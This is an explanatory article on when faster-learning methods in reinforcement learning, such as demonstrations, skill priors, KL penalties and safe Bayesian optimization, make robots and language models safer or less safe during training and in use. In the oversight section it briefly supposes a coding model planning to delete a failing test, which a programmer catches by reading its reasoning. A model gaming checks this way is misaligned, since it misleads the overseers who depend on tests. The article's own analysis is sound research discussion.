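# When Methods That Speed Up Learning Make AI Agents Safer, and When They Make Them Less Safe

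## Faster learning, and three ways to measure safety

Reinforcement learning (RL) methods train a machine to do a task through trial and error. An agent, which may be a robot, a game-playing program or a language model, acts in an environment and receives a reward, a number that scores how well it did. Learning this way usually takes a great many trials. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the need for so many trials as one of two basic barriers to training agents on physical machines. The other is safety, because an agent that cannot yet predict the effects of its actions may cause a catastrophic failure with any of them.

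Engineers have many ways to reduce the number of trials an agent needs. They can have it copy a recording of a person doing the task, build assumptions into the learner, add extra rewards, start from a model that has already learned something else, or train a small model on the outputs of a large one. They adopted these methods mainly for speed. The cases below cover the side effects on safety, some good and some bad. Researchers designed some other methods, such as the algorithm in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, for both speed and safety. These serve only as comparisons because we can learn little from them about what happens to safety when nobody is aiming for it.

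### The basic terms

A policy is the rule by which an agent chooses an action in each situation, and today it is usually a neural network. In the standard formulation, as laid out by Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, the learner looks for the policy π with the highest expected sum of rewards over a run of T steps:

V(π) = E[r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T]

The formula has no term for safety. A crash affects what the agent learns only by lowering the sum, so designers who care about crashes have to subtract a penalty for each one or set a separate limit on them.

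A learner is more sample-efficient if it needs fewer trials or examples to reach a given level of skill. Much of this efficiency comes from priors, which are anything a learner starts with that favours some behaviours or explanations before it has data on the task. A language model trained on much of the web before any RL has a very large prior, while a controller that assumes similar settings will give similar results has a small one. Reward shaping speeds up learning in a different way, by adding extra reward to the task's own, such as a little for every metre the agent moves closer to the goal.

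Behavioural cloning trains a policy to copy the actions in recorded demonstrations, without using a reward. This makes the problem ordinary supervised learning, with the situation as input and the expert's action as the right answer. Murphy describes a weakness of this method, which is that training measures the policy's errors in situations the expert visited, but in use the policy's own actions determine which situations come next. For example, a small steering error puts the car closer to the kerb than the expert ever drove. That position is out of distribution, meaning unlike the training data. The policy has no examples for it, so its next error may well be larger.

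Distillation trains a student model on the outputs of a teacher model. The student learns either to match the probabilities that the teacher assigns or to imitate the text that the teacher wrote (*MInTRL*, 2026). Like the cloned driver, the student has to continue from its own outputs, which can lead it away from anything in its training examples (*A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models*, 2026). On-policy distillation addresses this by having the student write the response while the teacher guides it.

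The KL penalty (after the statisticians Kullback and Leibler) is a training cost that grows as a policy's action probabilities move away from those of a reference policy. In language-model training the reference is often the model as it stood before RL. *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) gives the usual objective, which in simplified notation is to maximise

E[r] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀), where KL(π ‖ π₀) = Σ π(a) · ln(π(a) / π₀(a))

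The sum runs over the possible actions a, π₀ is the reference policy, and β controls how large the penalty is for moving away from it. If the two policies are identical, the penalty is zero.

In an invented case with two actions, the reference policy chooses A 90% of the time and B 10%. The reward is 0 for A and 1 for B, and β is 0.5. A policy that stays at the reference has zero divergence, so it scores its average reward, 0.1. A policy that splits its choices evenly has an average reward of 0.5 and a divergence of 0.5·ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5·ln(0.5/0.1), or about 0.51, so it scores roughly 0.24. A policy that chooses B 90% of the time has an average reward of 0.9 but a divergence of 1.76, so it scores only 0.02. Murphy derives the best policy, in which each action's probability is proportional to π₀(a)·exp(r(a)/β). The weights here are 0.9 for A and about 0.74 for B, so the best policy chooses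 B about 45% of the time. With β at 0.1, it chooses B more than 99.9% of the time.

The penalty measures distance from the reference, so it can be only as protective as the reference is. Suppose A is refusing a dangerous request, B is complying, and a faulty reward favours compliance. The penalty then preserves some of the refusals. If A is complying and B is refusing, it preserves some of the compliance instead.

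According to *Enhancing Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning with an Online Refiner* (2026), the KL penalty can also keep a policy from reaching the best solution, although RL on language models without any constraint often ends in incoherent text. *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (2026) notes that several groups have obtained better performance with no KL penalty.

### What "faster" can mean

A faster method may need fewer trials, less human data, less computation, or fewer generated tokens (the word fragments in which a language model writes). A method that saves one of these may not save the others. In *CRAX*, a set of simulated robot tasks for testing safe RL, Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) gave two standard algorithms, PPO and SAC, the same budget of 500 million steps on an arm-reaching task. PPO finished in 13 minutes and SAC in 41 on the same kind of chip. The equal number of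 steps also didn't mean equal learning, because SAC stores past steps and, in this set-up, trained on each one about 16 times. Running time usually matters most to an engineer with a good simulator, but the number of steps matters more on a real robot arm, because any step could break something.

Human attention is hard to classify because it is both a resource that researchers try to save and a safeguard. In *Improving Safety in Reinforcement Learning Using Model-Based Architectures and Human Intervention*, Prakash, Khatwani and colleagues (2019) wanted to reduce the time a person spends keeping an agent out of catastrophic states. They combined a learned model of the environment with a second learner that they trained by supervised learning. In small grid worlds, their agents learned from fewer samples and reached fewer catastrophic states than conventional agents did. But the same reduction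 in human time would make an agent less safe if nothing took over the person's job.

### Training, use and oversight

A safety violation is an event that the designers have marked as unsafe, such as a collision or a forbidden contact. García and Fernández (2014), in *Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning*, use the stricter concept of "error states", which end a run with damage to the agent or to something else. They also recommend a teacher's advice to make learning faster and safer, since random exploration wastes time and does harm.

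Training-time safety is how few violations occur while the agent is learning. A warehouse robot that breaks forty jars while learning to lift them has poor training-time safety, even if it never breaks another. Deployed safety is how safely the finished agent behaves in use. A delivery robot may have no accidents while learning in an empty yard, then hit a pram when it is used on a pavement. For language models, a common measure of deployed safety is the attack success rate, the share of harmful test requests that a model complies with.

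Oversight is people's ability to see what a system is doing and why, and to correct it. Suppose a programmer reads a coding model's chain of thought (the reasoning text it writes before its answer), sees a plan to delete a failing test, and stops the run. Without that text, the programmer would have discovered the deletion later or not at all.

An agent can do well on one of these measures and badly on another. Tomilin and colleagues compared four RL methods that try to keep unsafe events under a set limit. They scored how early in training each method earned high reward, on a scale where the best possible score is about 1. P3O had the highest average, 0.59, against 0.51 and 0.48 for two of the others. On all but one task, it also overshot the safety limit the most during training. In a task where a humanoid had to run without speeding, three of the four methods exceeded the limit during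 training, but all four met it by the end, so the final results alone would not show these violations.

The mismatch can also run the other way, since a clean training record may just mean that the agent has never met the danger. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (2019) reports a navigation task with a trap, in which some learners trained only on journeys that an agent had really made. Those journeys tended to avoid the trap, so the learners never found out what a trap was, and the deployed agents frequently crashed. The paper's own method generated imaginary journeys for a person to judge, and it learned to recognise every unsafe state in the test without visiting one.

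### Violations as a rate times a number of steps

The simplest argument that speed helps safety is a piece of arithmetic:

violations in training = violations per step × number of steps

A method that learns in a tenth of the steps, with the same rate of violations per step, causes a tenth as many violations during training. But the rate may not stay the same, and violations after training may matter too.

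In an invented example, learner B learns ten times as fast as the slow, careful learner A, but breaks rules twice as often while learning and ends up less safe in use.

| | Learner A | Learner B |
|---|---|---|
| Training steps | 100,000 | 10,000 |
| Violation rate in training | 1% | 2% |
| Violations in training | 1,000 | 200 |
| Steps in use | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Violation rate in use | 0.01% | 0.1% |
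| Violations in use | 100 | 1,000 |
| Total | 1,100 | 1,200 |

During training B is far ahead, with a fifth of A's violations despite double the rate. Over a million steps of use the ranking reverses. The two totals cross at about 889,000 steps of use, so B would be the better choice for a prototype that runs for a week and A for a product that runs for years. (This treats all violations as equally bad. A collision in a padded laboratory and one in a hospital corridor are plainly not.)

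Real violation rates also change during training. *Kernel-Based Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recorded the point by which 90% of an agent's violations had occurred, and found far fewer in the later stages. For a different algorithm, *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (2020) proves that total violations grow at most in proportion to the square root of the number of steps, if the safety threshold tightens suitably. If a learner's violations followed that square root exactly, cutting its steps to a tenth would still leave about 32% of the violations, rather than the 10% expected from the simple argument, because stopping sooner mostly removes the later, safer steps.

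How a faster method affects safety depends a good deal on which training steps it removes. *Directional Constraints for Efficient Exploration in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports an experiment that fixed a safety threshold the algorithm normally tunes for itself and removed an early warm-up period in which the agent explored without constraints. Learning speed and safety both improved, and the paper credits most of the safety gain to removing the warm-up.

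A high rate of violations can also outweigh the benefit of needing fewer trials. Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, tested MBPO, an algorithm that learns a model of its environment and so needs few real trials. MBPO was sample-efficient but had no mechanism for avoiding violations, and it had more of them than their own version, which adds a heavy penalty for predicted unsafe states.

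A count of violations also doesn't show how bad each one was. In *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*, Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024) compare two paths with similar total costs in a forbidden zone. One path stays inside for eight steps in a row, while the other never stays longer than three. A common measure, the cost rate (all costs divided by all training steps), is nearly the same for both. Eckel and colleagues argue that the long stay does more harm and teaches the agent less, because the agent needs to learn where the boundary is.

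### What a comparison has to state

Whether a method counts as safer depends on the baseline. In *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* (2026), agents that trained inside a learned simulator entered no unsafe states during training, while a conventional RL agent in the real environment spent roughly 50,000 steps on forbidden grass. But the conventional agent was trained to maximise reward and was not told to keep off the grass. A baseline with a safety limit would have been harder to beat. Two of the tasks in *CRAX* have the opposite problem. Even an agent with no safety limit ends up within the permitted level, so those tasks cannot be used to distinguish a safe method from an unsafe one.

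A comparison should also state what it holds equal. Suppose again that A and B violate constraints at constant rates during training. If both stop after 10,000 steps, A has 100 violations and B has 200, so A looks safer. If each trains until it can do the job, A has 1,000 and B has 200, so B looks safer. Both comparisons are legitimate. Equal steps suits someone with a fixed number of trials, and equal skill suits someone who needs a working robot. Equal data matters most when only one learner gets demonstrations, because the demonstrations may then account for a difference that seems to come from the algorithm.

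Safety comparisons can also depend on whether violations are counted per opportunity or per hour. *SafeManip* (2026) tested one robot model after three kinds of training. Its success rate rose from 17.8% to 54.7%, while violations per opportunity stayed between 0.049 and 0.055. A robot that gets further into its tasks may have more opportunities to do damage, so it could commit more violations per hour even if its rate per opportunity stays flat. The average also hid a drop in grasp-stability violations, from 0.044 to 0.025 per opportunity, and a rise in containment violations, from 0.038 to 0.082.

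Finally, RL results vary a lot between runs that differ only in their random seed. When Tomilin and colleagues repeated their experiments, the margin of error on the final scores was about 90% of the average with two runs, 40% with three and 22% with five. A 20% difference in violations between two methods, with three runs each, is therefore very weak evidence that either is safer.

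## Demonstrations and learned skills for robots

A robot arm with no prior knowledge starts by moving at random and then repeats whatever earned a reward. This works badly when the reward comes only at the end of the job. An arm that has to lift a block earns nothing until it has grasped the block, which almost never happens through random movements. Recordings of someone doing the job remove much of this random search, because the learner can start from movements that lead to the reward. Engineers rely on the same idea when they train cars on human driving or build robots on pretrained vision and language models.

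Nair, McGrew and colleagues (2017) tried this on a simulated arm in *Overcoming Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Demonstrations*. They recorded 100 demonstrations in virtual reality and used them throughout training. Each update combined 1,024 steps of the robot's own experience with 128 steps from the demonstrations. On the demonstration steps, the update also moved the policy towards the person's action, but only where that action scored higher than the policy's choice by the learner's own estimates. The robot therefore copied the person less as its own actions became better than theirs.

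Nair and colleagues measured speedups over RL without demonstrations of about fourfold for pushing a block to a target and twofold for sliding a puck, though they describe the speedup as an order of magnitude. RL alone never succeeded on the harder tasks, such as stacking three blocks, so no speedup can be calculated for them. On that stacking task, the full method succeeded 99% of the time, compared with 1% for behavioural cloning alone.

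They did not measure safety, but some of their details are relevant to it. Copying the demonstrations first and then switching to ordinary RL was no better than copying alone, because the critic (the network that estimates future reward) was still untrained and its inaccurate estimates wiped out the copied policy in the first round of training. Presumably any careful behavior in that policy would be lost too, so a robot that starts out copying a safe demonstration may not stay safe for long.

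The copying term also led the robot to take more risks. Without it, a robot learning to stack four blocks added one block and then stopped, because trying to add another might knock over blocks already earning reward. The team also discarded more than half of its stacking demonstrations because the demonstrator had knocked over the tower when letting go. Discarding them is sensible if the aim is speed, but it leaves the policy with no examples of an accident.

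### A safe teacher and small random changes

García and Fernández designed their algorithm, PI-SRL, for tasks in which random exploration would wreck the machine. It needs a teacher, which must be safe but can be mediocre. In their experiments, the teacher was a simple automatic controller.

In the first stage, the agent builds a memory of situations, each paired with an action. When it meets a new situation, it finds the nearest one in memory. If the two are closer than a set threshold, the new situation counts as known and the agent repeats the stored action. Otherwise the teacher acts, and the agent stores the new situation with the teacher's action.

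Having the agent already in control while the memory fills up makes a large difference. On a simulated helicopter, García and Fernández first tried storing everything the teacher did. After 100 flights they had 600,000 pairs, but the copy still crashed continually because its small errors carried it into positions the teacher had never visited, like the cloned driver drifting towards the kerb. PI-SRL used fewer than 50,000 pairs and had no crashes, because the teacher's advice covered the positions that the copy's own errors led to.

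The second stage tries to improve on the teacher. In known situations the agent adds a little random noise to the stored action, drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. In unknown situations the teacher takes over until the agent is back on familiar ground. The algorithm updates its memory only from runs that score within about 5% of the best run so far, which keeps bad runs out. Within a good run, a noisy action replaces the stored one only if the result was better than expected:

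r + γ·V(s′) − V(s) > 0

Here r is the reward for the step, V(s) and V(s′) are the estimated future rewards from the old and new situations, and γ is a factor that gives later rewards less weight.

The designer can use σ to choose how much risk to take. In a simulated parking task with σ at 0.0009, the car had no collisions in 500 trials, but it parked only slightly better than its teacher. With σ at 0.09, it found a shorter way around an obstacle and earned the most reward, but averaged 78.8 collisions. With σ at 0.9, it had many more collisions and earned less reward.

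The helicopter results are more encouraging because the agent improved a lot without crashing. The score was a penalty for straying from a target position, and the teacher averaged about 78,000 per flight. Over 5,000 flights with the noise level σ at 0.0009, PI-SRL averaged about 36,000 and never crashed. With ten times as much noise, the penalty fell to about 15,000, but the helicopter sometimes crashed. The winner of the helicopter event in a 2009 RL competition did slightly better, at about 14,000, but crashed significantly more often.

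García and Fernández also compared PI-SRL with an algorithm that learns from experience how likely each situation is to end in a crash. Both started from the same copied policy. The other algorithm needed about 3,000 flights to learn the risks, because it could only find out where crashes happen by crashing. PI-SRL avoids this learning period by treating every unfamiliar situation as dangerous.

This protection depends on conditions staying the same. When García and Fernández tripled the noise in the car's controls, a policy that had parked without a single collision hit the wall repeatedly, even with σ at zero. The quality of the starting policy mattered too. A helicopter whose starting policy crashed occasionally had more crashes in training than one whose starting policy didn't crash, although it ended up flying about as well. One whose starting policy crashed on nearly every flight also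 had more crashes, and it got stuck with a worse policy.

Karimpanal, Rana and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Transferable Domain Priors for Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, object that a safe teacher is often unavailable. They also doubt that plain distance is always a good test of familiarity. For example, two camera images may differ in only a few pixels even though the gripper is touching the glass in just one of them. In their grid-world test, PI-SRL started marginally better than their method but hardly improved afterwards.

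### Planning back to familiar ground

SAVED, an algorithm from Berkeley, replaces the teacher with a learned model of the robot. In *Extending Deep Model Predictive Control with Safety Augmented Value Estimation from Demonstrations* (2019), Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues wanted to train directly on a real surgical robot, whose arms are delicate and expensive. They gave the algorithm 100 hand-coded demonstrations with added noise. These were inefficient but completed the task and stayed within the limits.

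At every step SAVED draws up many short sequences of actions and simulates each one several times with its learned model. It then throws out a sequence for either of two reasons:

- Too many of the simulated runs break a safety constraint. The user sets the tolerance.
- Any of the simulated runs ends too far from every state in which the robot has previously gone on to finish the task. At first these states come from the demonstrations, and each new success adds more.

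From the remaining action sequences, SAVED picks the one with the lowest expected cost, carries out its first action and plans again. The cost is the time spent away from the goal during the plan, plus an estimate of the time still needed afterwards. It learns this estimate from the demonstrations and then refines it with experience.

The main test was tying a surgical knot. One arm followed a fixed program while the other learned to wrap the thread, and the learning arm had to stay inside a one-centimetre tube around a reference path. In 50 training attempts, which took about an hour, it succeeded more than 75% of the time, with any violation counted as a failure. After training, the robot tied the knot in all 20 trials. The learning arm took 21.9 steps on average, compared with 34 in the demonstrations.

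The other algorithms in the comparison had the same demonstrations, so the results also show that demonstrations alone guarantee little. SAC, a standard RL algorithm, broke the constraint on almost every attempt despite a large penalty for each violation, and it never tied the knot. Another planner used SAVED's constraint check without its estimate of remaining time or its rule about ending near past successes. It rarely broke the constraint but almost never succeeded.

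On a second task, tracing a figure eight, the same planner broke the constraint nearly every time. Thananjeyan and colleagues suspect its planning horizon was the cause. Because it had no estimate of the time remaining, it had to plan 30 steps ahead to reach the goal, and few random sequences of that length stay inside a narrow tube. SAVED planned 10 steps ahead. If they are right, the demonstrations improved speed and safety through the same mechanism, because a good estimate of the time remaining allows shorter plans, which are easier to keep safe.

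The robot results need some qualification. For the knot, the user's tolerance allowed sequences in which up to 35% of the simulated runs broke the constraint, and real violations occasionally occurred. The constraint was to stay close to a reference path, which favours any method that stays near its demonstrations. In simulated navigation tasks with obstacles, where this doesn't apply, SAVED had no violations. The rival algorithms, including the one from Nair and colleagues, also mostly kept to the constraints there but made almost no progress in the first 100 attempts, so SAVED's advantage in those tasks was mainly speed.

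### A prior trained only on successes

PI-SRL and SAVED learn a task from demonstrations of that task. A skill prior is learned from recordings of many tasks, to help a robot learn a new one quickly. *SAFER* (Slack, Chow and colleagues, 2022) tested how an existing skill prior, PARROT, affects safety.

PARROT trains a neural network f that turns a camera image s and a list of numbers z into an action, a = f(z; s). Training adjusts the network so that numbers drawn at random from a bell curve around zero produce the kinds of actions that appear in the recordings. On a new task, the RL agent chooses z instead of motor commands. Even its random early choices then tend to produce movements that look like reaching and grasping.

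The test tasks came from the board game Operation. A simulated arm had to lift an object out of a container, and every step on which the arm touched the container counted as a violation. Slack and colleagues collected a million steps of data from a scripted controller on 40 such tasks. They trained PARROT only on safe steps from successful runs. Then they ran each method for 50,000 steps on six of the harder tasks. SAC learned from scratch, and SAFER is their own method. The table gives the average number of violations with its standard deviation, and the success rate.

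| Task | SAC violations | PARROT violations | SAFER violations | SAC success | PARROT success | SAFER success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,045 ± 236 | 6,332 ± 3,026 | 610 ± 184 | 0% | 0% | 21.0% |
| 2 | 876 ± 117 | 307 ± 291 | 51 ± 61 | 0% | 12.8% | 87.4% |
| 3 | 1,055 ± 216 | 13 ± 21 | 10 ± 14 | 0% | 25.7% | 89.3% |
| 4 | 2,736 ± 147 | 541 ± 461 | 455 ± 470 | 0% | 16.1% | 28.1% |
| 5 | 2,188 ± 405 | 2,414 ± 314 | 1,707 ± 292 | 0% | 33.9% | 54.4% |
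| 6 | 756 ± 293 | 932 ± 844 | 7 ± 9 | 2.3% | 6.3% | 83.3% |

PARROT had fewer violations than SAC on tasks 2, 3 and 4, and more on tasks 1, 5 and 6. On tasks 5 and 6, the spreads overlap so much that the difference may well be due to chance. On task 1, PARROT seems to have really increased violations, although the runs varied enormously, with a standard deviation of 3,026.

PARROT's violations varied much more between tasks than SAC's. PARROT had nearly 500 times as many violations on its worst task as on its best, while SAC had under four times as many. One plausible reason is that a prior makes the robot repeat similar movements. The robot can then clear one container's rim nearly every time but clip another's nearly every time, whereas random movements do a moderate amount of damage on every task.

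SAC is also a weak baseline here because it learned almost nothing in 50,000 steps. It would have needed many more steps to reach PARROT's success rate, with more violations along the way, so a comparison at equal skill would probably favour PARROT on most of these tasks. Task 1 is the exception, because PARROT never succeeded there either and its robot touched the container three times as often as SAC's.

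Slack and colleagues trace the problem to the training data. PARROT's training raises the probability of the good actions in its recordings. The recordings contain no bad actions, so nothing in the training directly lowers the probability of one. Bad actions are also out of distribution, and earlier research had found that networks of this kind sometimes assign a higher probability to out-of-distribution data than to their training data.

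Some direct evidence supports this explanation. On held-out data, PARROT gave high probability to many unsafe actions, and SAFER gave them much less. PARROT's violations also peaked early in training, when an agent relies most on its prior. The explanation fits less well with the same prior's strong results on task 3.

PI-SRL and SAVED also copied only safe behaviour but did not have this problem. A likely reason is that both explicitly check how far the robot is from anything in their data, and SAVED also knows the constraint in advance. Such distance checks are harder with camera images. Thananjeyan and colleagues found SAVED's check reasonable for tasks whose state is described by fewer than 17 numbers, but each image in the grasping tasks has 2,304 pixels.

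### Teaching the prior what to avoid

SAFER keeps PARROT's design and adds unsafe examples, labelled as unsafe. It also adds a "safety variable" c, a short list of numbers that a second network computes from the last several camera images. This can hold information that the current image lacks, such as the position of an object that the arm is now hiding. Training maximises

E[ log p(a | s, c) − λ · log p(a_unsafe | s, c) ] − KL(q ‖ p₀)

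The first term is ordinary imitation, and it grows as the recorded safe action a becomes more probable. The second term, weighted by λ, grows as the recorded unsafe action becomes less probable. In the last term, q is the distribution from which the method draws c, and p₀ is a simple fixed distribution. The KL penalty keeps q close to p₀, which stabilised training. When Slack and colleagues removed this probabilistic treatment of c, training quickly diverged.

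In an invented example, two priors both give the safe action a probability of 0.4. The first gives an unsafe action 0.3 and the second gives it 0.01, with the rest going to harmless actions. Under imitation alone, both priors score ln 0.4, or −0.92, so training does not favour either. Adding the second term with λ at 0.1 raises the first prior's score to −0.80 and the second's to −0.46, so training favours the second prior.

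The second term can grow without limit as the unsafe probability approaches zero, so Slack and colleagues used a λ of 0.0001 or less and froze the term whenever it began to diverge.

SAFER also restricts the agent to values of z near zero, where the most probable actions lie. The researchers set the limit so that at most 15% of the recorded actions inside it were unsafe. A much tighter limit reduced violations further but left the robot unable to do the task. The researchers also prove that some limit exists inside which every action is safe, but they assume most of what one would want the proof to show, namely that the trained prior already ranks all safe actions far above all unsafe ones.

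SAFER had the fewest violations and the highest success rate on all six tasks, though its lead over PARROT in violations on tasks 3 and 4 is well within the spread. To isolate the effect of the unsafe examples, the researchers also tested a version with the safety variable but without the second term. It had 2,085 violations on task 6, against 7 for the full method, and did worse on every other task as well. The labels also matter, since adding unsafe steps to PARROT's training as if they were good ones increased violations and reduced success.

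Another baseline suggests that even a prior trained this way is not safe in every use. The baseline took 90% of its actions from the SAFER prior and the rest from a separate SAC agent. It had more violations than plain SAC on all six tasks and hardly ever succeeded. So the safety of the full method must depend partly on how the agent acts through the prior, making choices that are limited and that improve with practice.

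SAFER needs unsafe examples to learn from. These are easy to collect in a simulator, but on real machines they are records of accidents, real or staged, which the violation counts in the table leave out. A hospital with no record of a robot injuring a patient has no data for the second term. The labels are a smaller obstacle than they seem, because PARROT also needed them in this experiment to filter out the unsafe steps.

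### How much prior data, and what kind

Karimpanal and colleagues found a way to learn what to avoid without safety labels. Their method starts with several tasks an agent has already mastered in the same surroundings. For each action in each situation, it calculates how much worse that action is than the best one. It records actions that are bad for every task, such as walking into a wall, in a prior. When the agent explores on a new task, it usually rejects any action the prior rates below average. In a grid world, this reduced collisions and sped up learning.

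Karimpanal and colleagues also derive how much protection such a prior gives. Compared with random exploration, it multiplies the chance of an unsafe exploratory action by

1 − ρ(|A|·C − U) / (|A| − U)

where |A| is the number of available actions, U is the number of unsafe ones, ρ is how often the agent consults the prior, and C is the probability that the prior recognises an unsafe action as unsafe. The derivation assumes that the prior always rules out U actions, rightly or wrongly.

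With four actions, one of them unsafe, and a ρ of 0.95, a perfect prior cuts the danger to 5% of the random rate. A prior that is right half the time cuts it only to 68%, and one that is right 25% of the time gives no benefit. A prior that is always wrong makes exploration about 32% more dangerous than having no prior, because it keeps ruling out a harmless action and leaves the agent picking from three actions, one of them unsafe, instead of four. PARROT's result on task 1 may be an example of this effect.

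A prior can also go out of date. When Karimpanal and colleagues moved most of the obstacles in their grid world two squares up and two to the right, the old prior did not help as a starting point for learning a new one, although it had helped after smaller changes. Their method also requires the agent to master the first few tasks without any protection.

The amount of data a prior needs depends on how unpredictable the environment is. García and Fernández calculated that their agent needed at most 207 stored cases to copy the teacher in the parking task, but up to 49,735 in the helicopter task, where the wind changes. Thananjeyan and colleagues prove that SAVED stays within its constraints under idealised conditions, including that the demonstrations cover enough situations for the robot always to have a way back. They note that the data needed for this depends on how random the environment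 is.

In *Reinforcement Learning by Guided Safe Exploration*, Yang, Simão and colleagues separate learning to be safe from learning the task. They first train a "guide" policy in a laboratory or simulator, where accidents are acceptable. The guide gets no task reward and learns to move around as widely as possible while keeping its safety costs under a limit. A guide that stood still would be safe but would collect no useful data. On the real task, the guide gathers the first experience, and a second policy, the student, learns from it. While the student is unreliable, training also pulls its behaviour towards the guide's. In one version, the guide takes back control whenever the student becomes unsafe.

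Yang and colleagues report that students learned faster with a guide than from scratch or by adapting an existing policy, without breaking the safety limit on the real task. The limit applies to the average total safety penalty per run, so it allows a few unsafe actions. The result assumes that the laboratory reproduces everything about the real world that affects safety, and it does not count the guide's own accidents.

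Recent work has focused on the quality of the recordings. Gao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Expert Behavior Prior Reinforcement Learning* that fixed sets of demonstrations are often too uniform and too mediocre to make good priors, and that better ones are expensive and risky to collect. Their algorithm uses no demonstrations and builds the prior during training from the agent's own experience, favouring actions with high estimated value. In simulated control tasks this made learning faster and steadier. Gao and colleagues did not count safety violations, but there is some reason to worry about them early in training, when the agent has not yet built a prior to protect it and its actions are closest to random.

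## Prior assumptions when a controller is tuned under safety limits

Many robots run on controllers much simpler than a neural network. A drone's position controller can be a formula with two adjustable numbers, called gains. One sets how hard the drone corrects position errors, and the other sets how strongly it damps its speed. An engineer usually finds good gains by trial and error, and a bad choice can make the drone unstable.

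Bayesian optimization automates this search. After each trial it updates a statistical model of how performance depends on the settings, then uses that model to choose the next trial. It needs few trials because it picks informative ones, which tend to be far from settings the robot has already tried. Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause (2015), in *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes*, point out that this often causes failures early in the search. In their drone task, ordinary Bayesian optimization would have started with unstable gains because the model was most uncertain there.

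Safe Bayesian optimization lets the robot try only settings that the model predicts are safe. These predictions depend on a prior, which is usually an assumption that an engineer writes down before the first trial, unlike the priors that researchers fit to robot demonstrations.

### The model and the rule

The usual model is a Gaussian process. For each setting, it gives a mean, which is the best guess of performance, and a standard deviation, which measures how uncertain that guess is. The standard deviation is small near a measurement and grows with distance, at a rate that depends on the length-scale. A long length-scale means the engineer assumes performance changes slowly between settings, so a single measurement is informative about a wide range of them.

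An algorithm called SafeOpt turns this model into a safety rule. In the version that Berkenkamp and colleagues used, the robot may try a setting x only if

μ(x) − β·σ(x) ≥ h

where μ is the mean, σ is the standard deviation, h is the lowest acceptable performance and β is the number of standard deviations the designer wants as a margin. The search has to start from a setting that is known to be safe. SafeOpt then looks at allowed settings that might be the best, or that might enlarge the allowed region, and picks the one with the most uncertain performance. This is often at the edge of the region.

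### One measurement and two length-scales

Suppose a robot has one setting, x, and its performance must not fall below 0. Before any trials, the model has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 everywhere. The robot tries x = 0 and measures a performance of exactly 1, with no noise. With the common squared-exponential kernel (the formula for how strongly two settings are related), the model's prediction at a distance d from the measurement is

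mean = k, standard deviation = √(1 − k²), where k = exp(−d² / 2ℓ²)

and ℓ is the length-scale. With β at 2, the rule allows a setting if k is at least 2√(1 − k²). This means k must be at least 0.894, so the allowed region reaches 0.47 length-scales from the measurement. The robot may move to 0.47 if the length-scale is 1, and to 0.94 if it is 2.

Suppose the true performance is cos(πx/1.2), which crosses the limit at x = 0.6. With the shorter length-scale, the robot's first move takes it to 0.47 at most, where performance is 0.33. The longer length-scale would save trials if the robot had to travel far, but it also permits a move to 0.94, where performance is −0.78. If the true performance were cos(πx/4) instead, it would stay above the limit until x = 2, so the move to 0.94 would be safe and the longer length-scale would only make the search faster.

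So one parameter sets both speed and safety, and its effect on safety depends on whether the assumption is true.

Even a short length-scale can be unsafe. If the robot in the first case tries 0.47 and measures 0.33, the rule with length-scale 1 allows it to go to just under 0.62, slightly past the limit, because a length-scale of 1 is still a little too long for that curve.

A larger β gives some protection, but it may not correct for a bad length-scale. In this example, the first move can reach a distance of ℓ·√ln(1 + 1/β²). Raising β to 3 cuts that distance from 0.47 to 0.32 length-scales. With a length-scale of 2, the robot may still go to 0.65, which is unsafe.

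A length-scale that is too long is also harder to notice than one that is too short, because the search makes good progress until a trial goes wrong. A length-scale that is too short makes the search visibly slow, which may tempt the engineer to lengthen it.

### Thirty flights with a drone

Berkenkamp and colleagues tested the method on a small commercial drone, a Parrot AR.Drone 2.0. The drone had to move one metre sideways, and each trial's score covered five seconds of flight. The algorithm could choose from 10,000 combinations of two gains, including some that would certainly cause a crash. It started with a combination that was stable but performed poorly. A combination counted as unsafe if it performed significantly worse than this starting point.

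The team set β to 2 and assumed a length-scale of 0.05 for both gains. Each gain ranged from −0.6 to 0.1, which is 14 length-scales, so the assumption was fairly cautious. Over 30 flights, the algorithm found gains that gave a smooth, fast response, and it never tried an unsafe setting.

This is a good result on a real machine, but limited evidence about the rate of violations. Even if the flights were independent, 30 of them without a violation would not rule out a violation rate of nearly 10% per flight. Berkenkamp and colleagues say that stronger assumptions make the algorithm converge faster, and that the engineer has to weigh this against the risk that the model is wrong. They didn't repeat the search with a longer length-scale, so the flights do not measure this trade-off.

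*Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (2016), which reports the same drone experiment in more detail, fixes the length-scale before the first flight and argues against estimating it from the measurements as they come in. Because the algorithm chooses its own data, the estimates can be poor, and the true performance may then fall outside the model's margins. For instance, a few early measurements on a flat stretch could suggest a long length-scale just before performance drops sharply. The paper accepts that a less informative prior will need more trials.

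### Learning the prior from earlier tasks

Data from tuning similar machines is a better basis for choosing a prior than an engineer's intuition. Rothfuss, Koenig and colleagues (2022) use data from earlier tasks this way in *Meta-Learning Priors for Safe Bayesian Optimization*, starting with the length-scale and the prior variance. A length-scale that is too long or a variance that is too small makes the model over-confident, and the opposite errors make the search slow.

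Their method scores each candidate pair of values on calibration and sharpness. It fits the model to the first part of an old data set and predicts the rest. The model is calibrated if, at each confidence level tested from 80% to 100%, its intervals contain at least that percentage of the remaining measurements. It is sharp if its intervals are narrow. The method then looks for the sharpest model that is still calibrated, which gives the prior that allows the fastest tuning among those the old data do not contradict.

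In a second step, Rothfuss and colleagues train neural networks to produce a more detailed prior, which can include the typical shape of the performance curve. Where the old data are sparse, a KL penalty pulls this learned prior back towards the more cautious Gaussian process calibrated in the first step.

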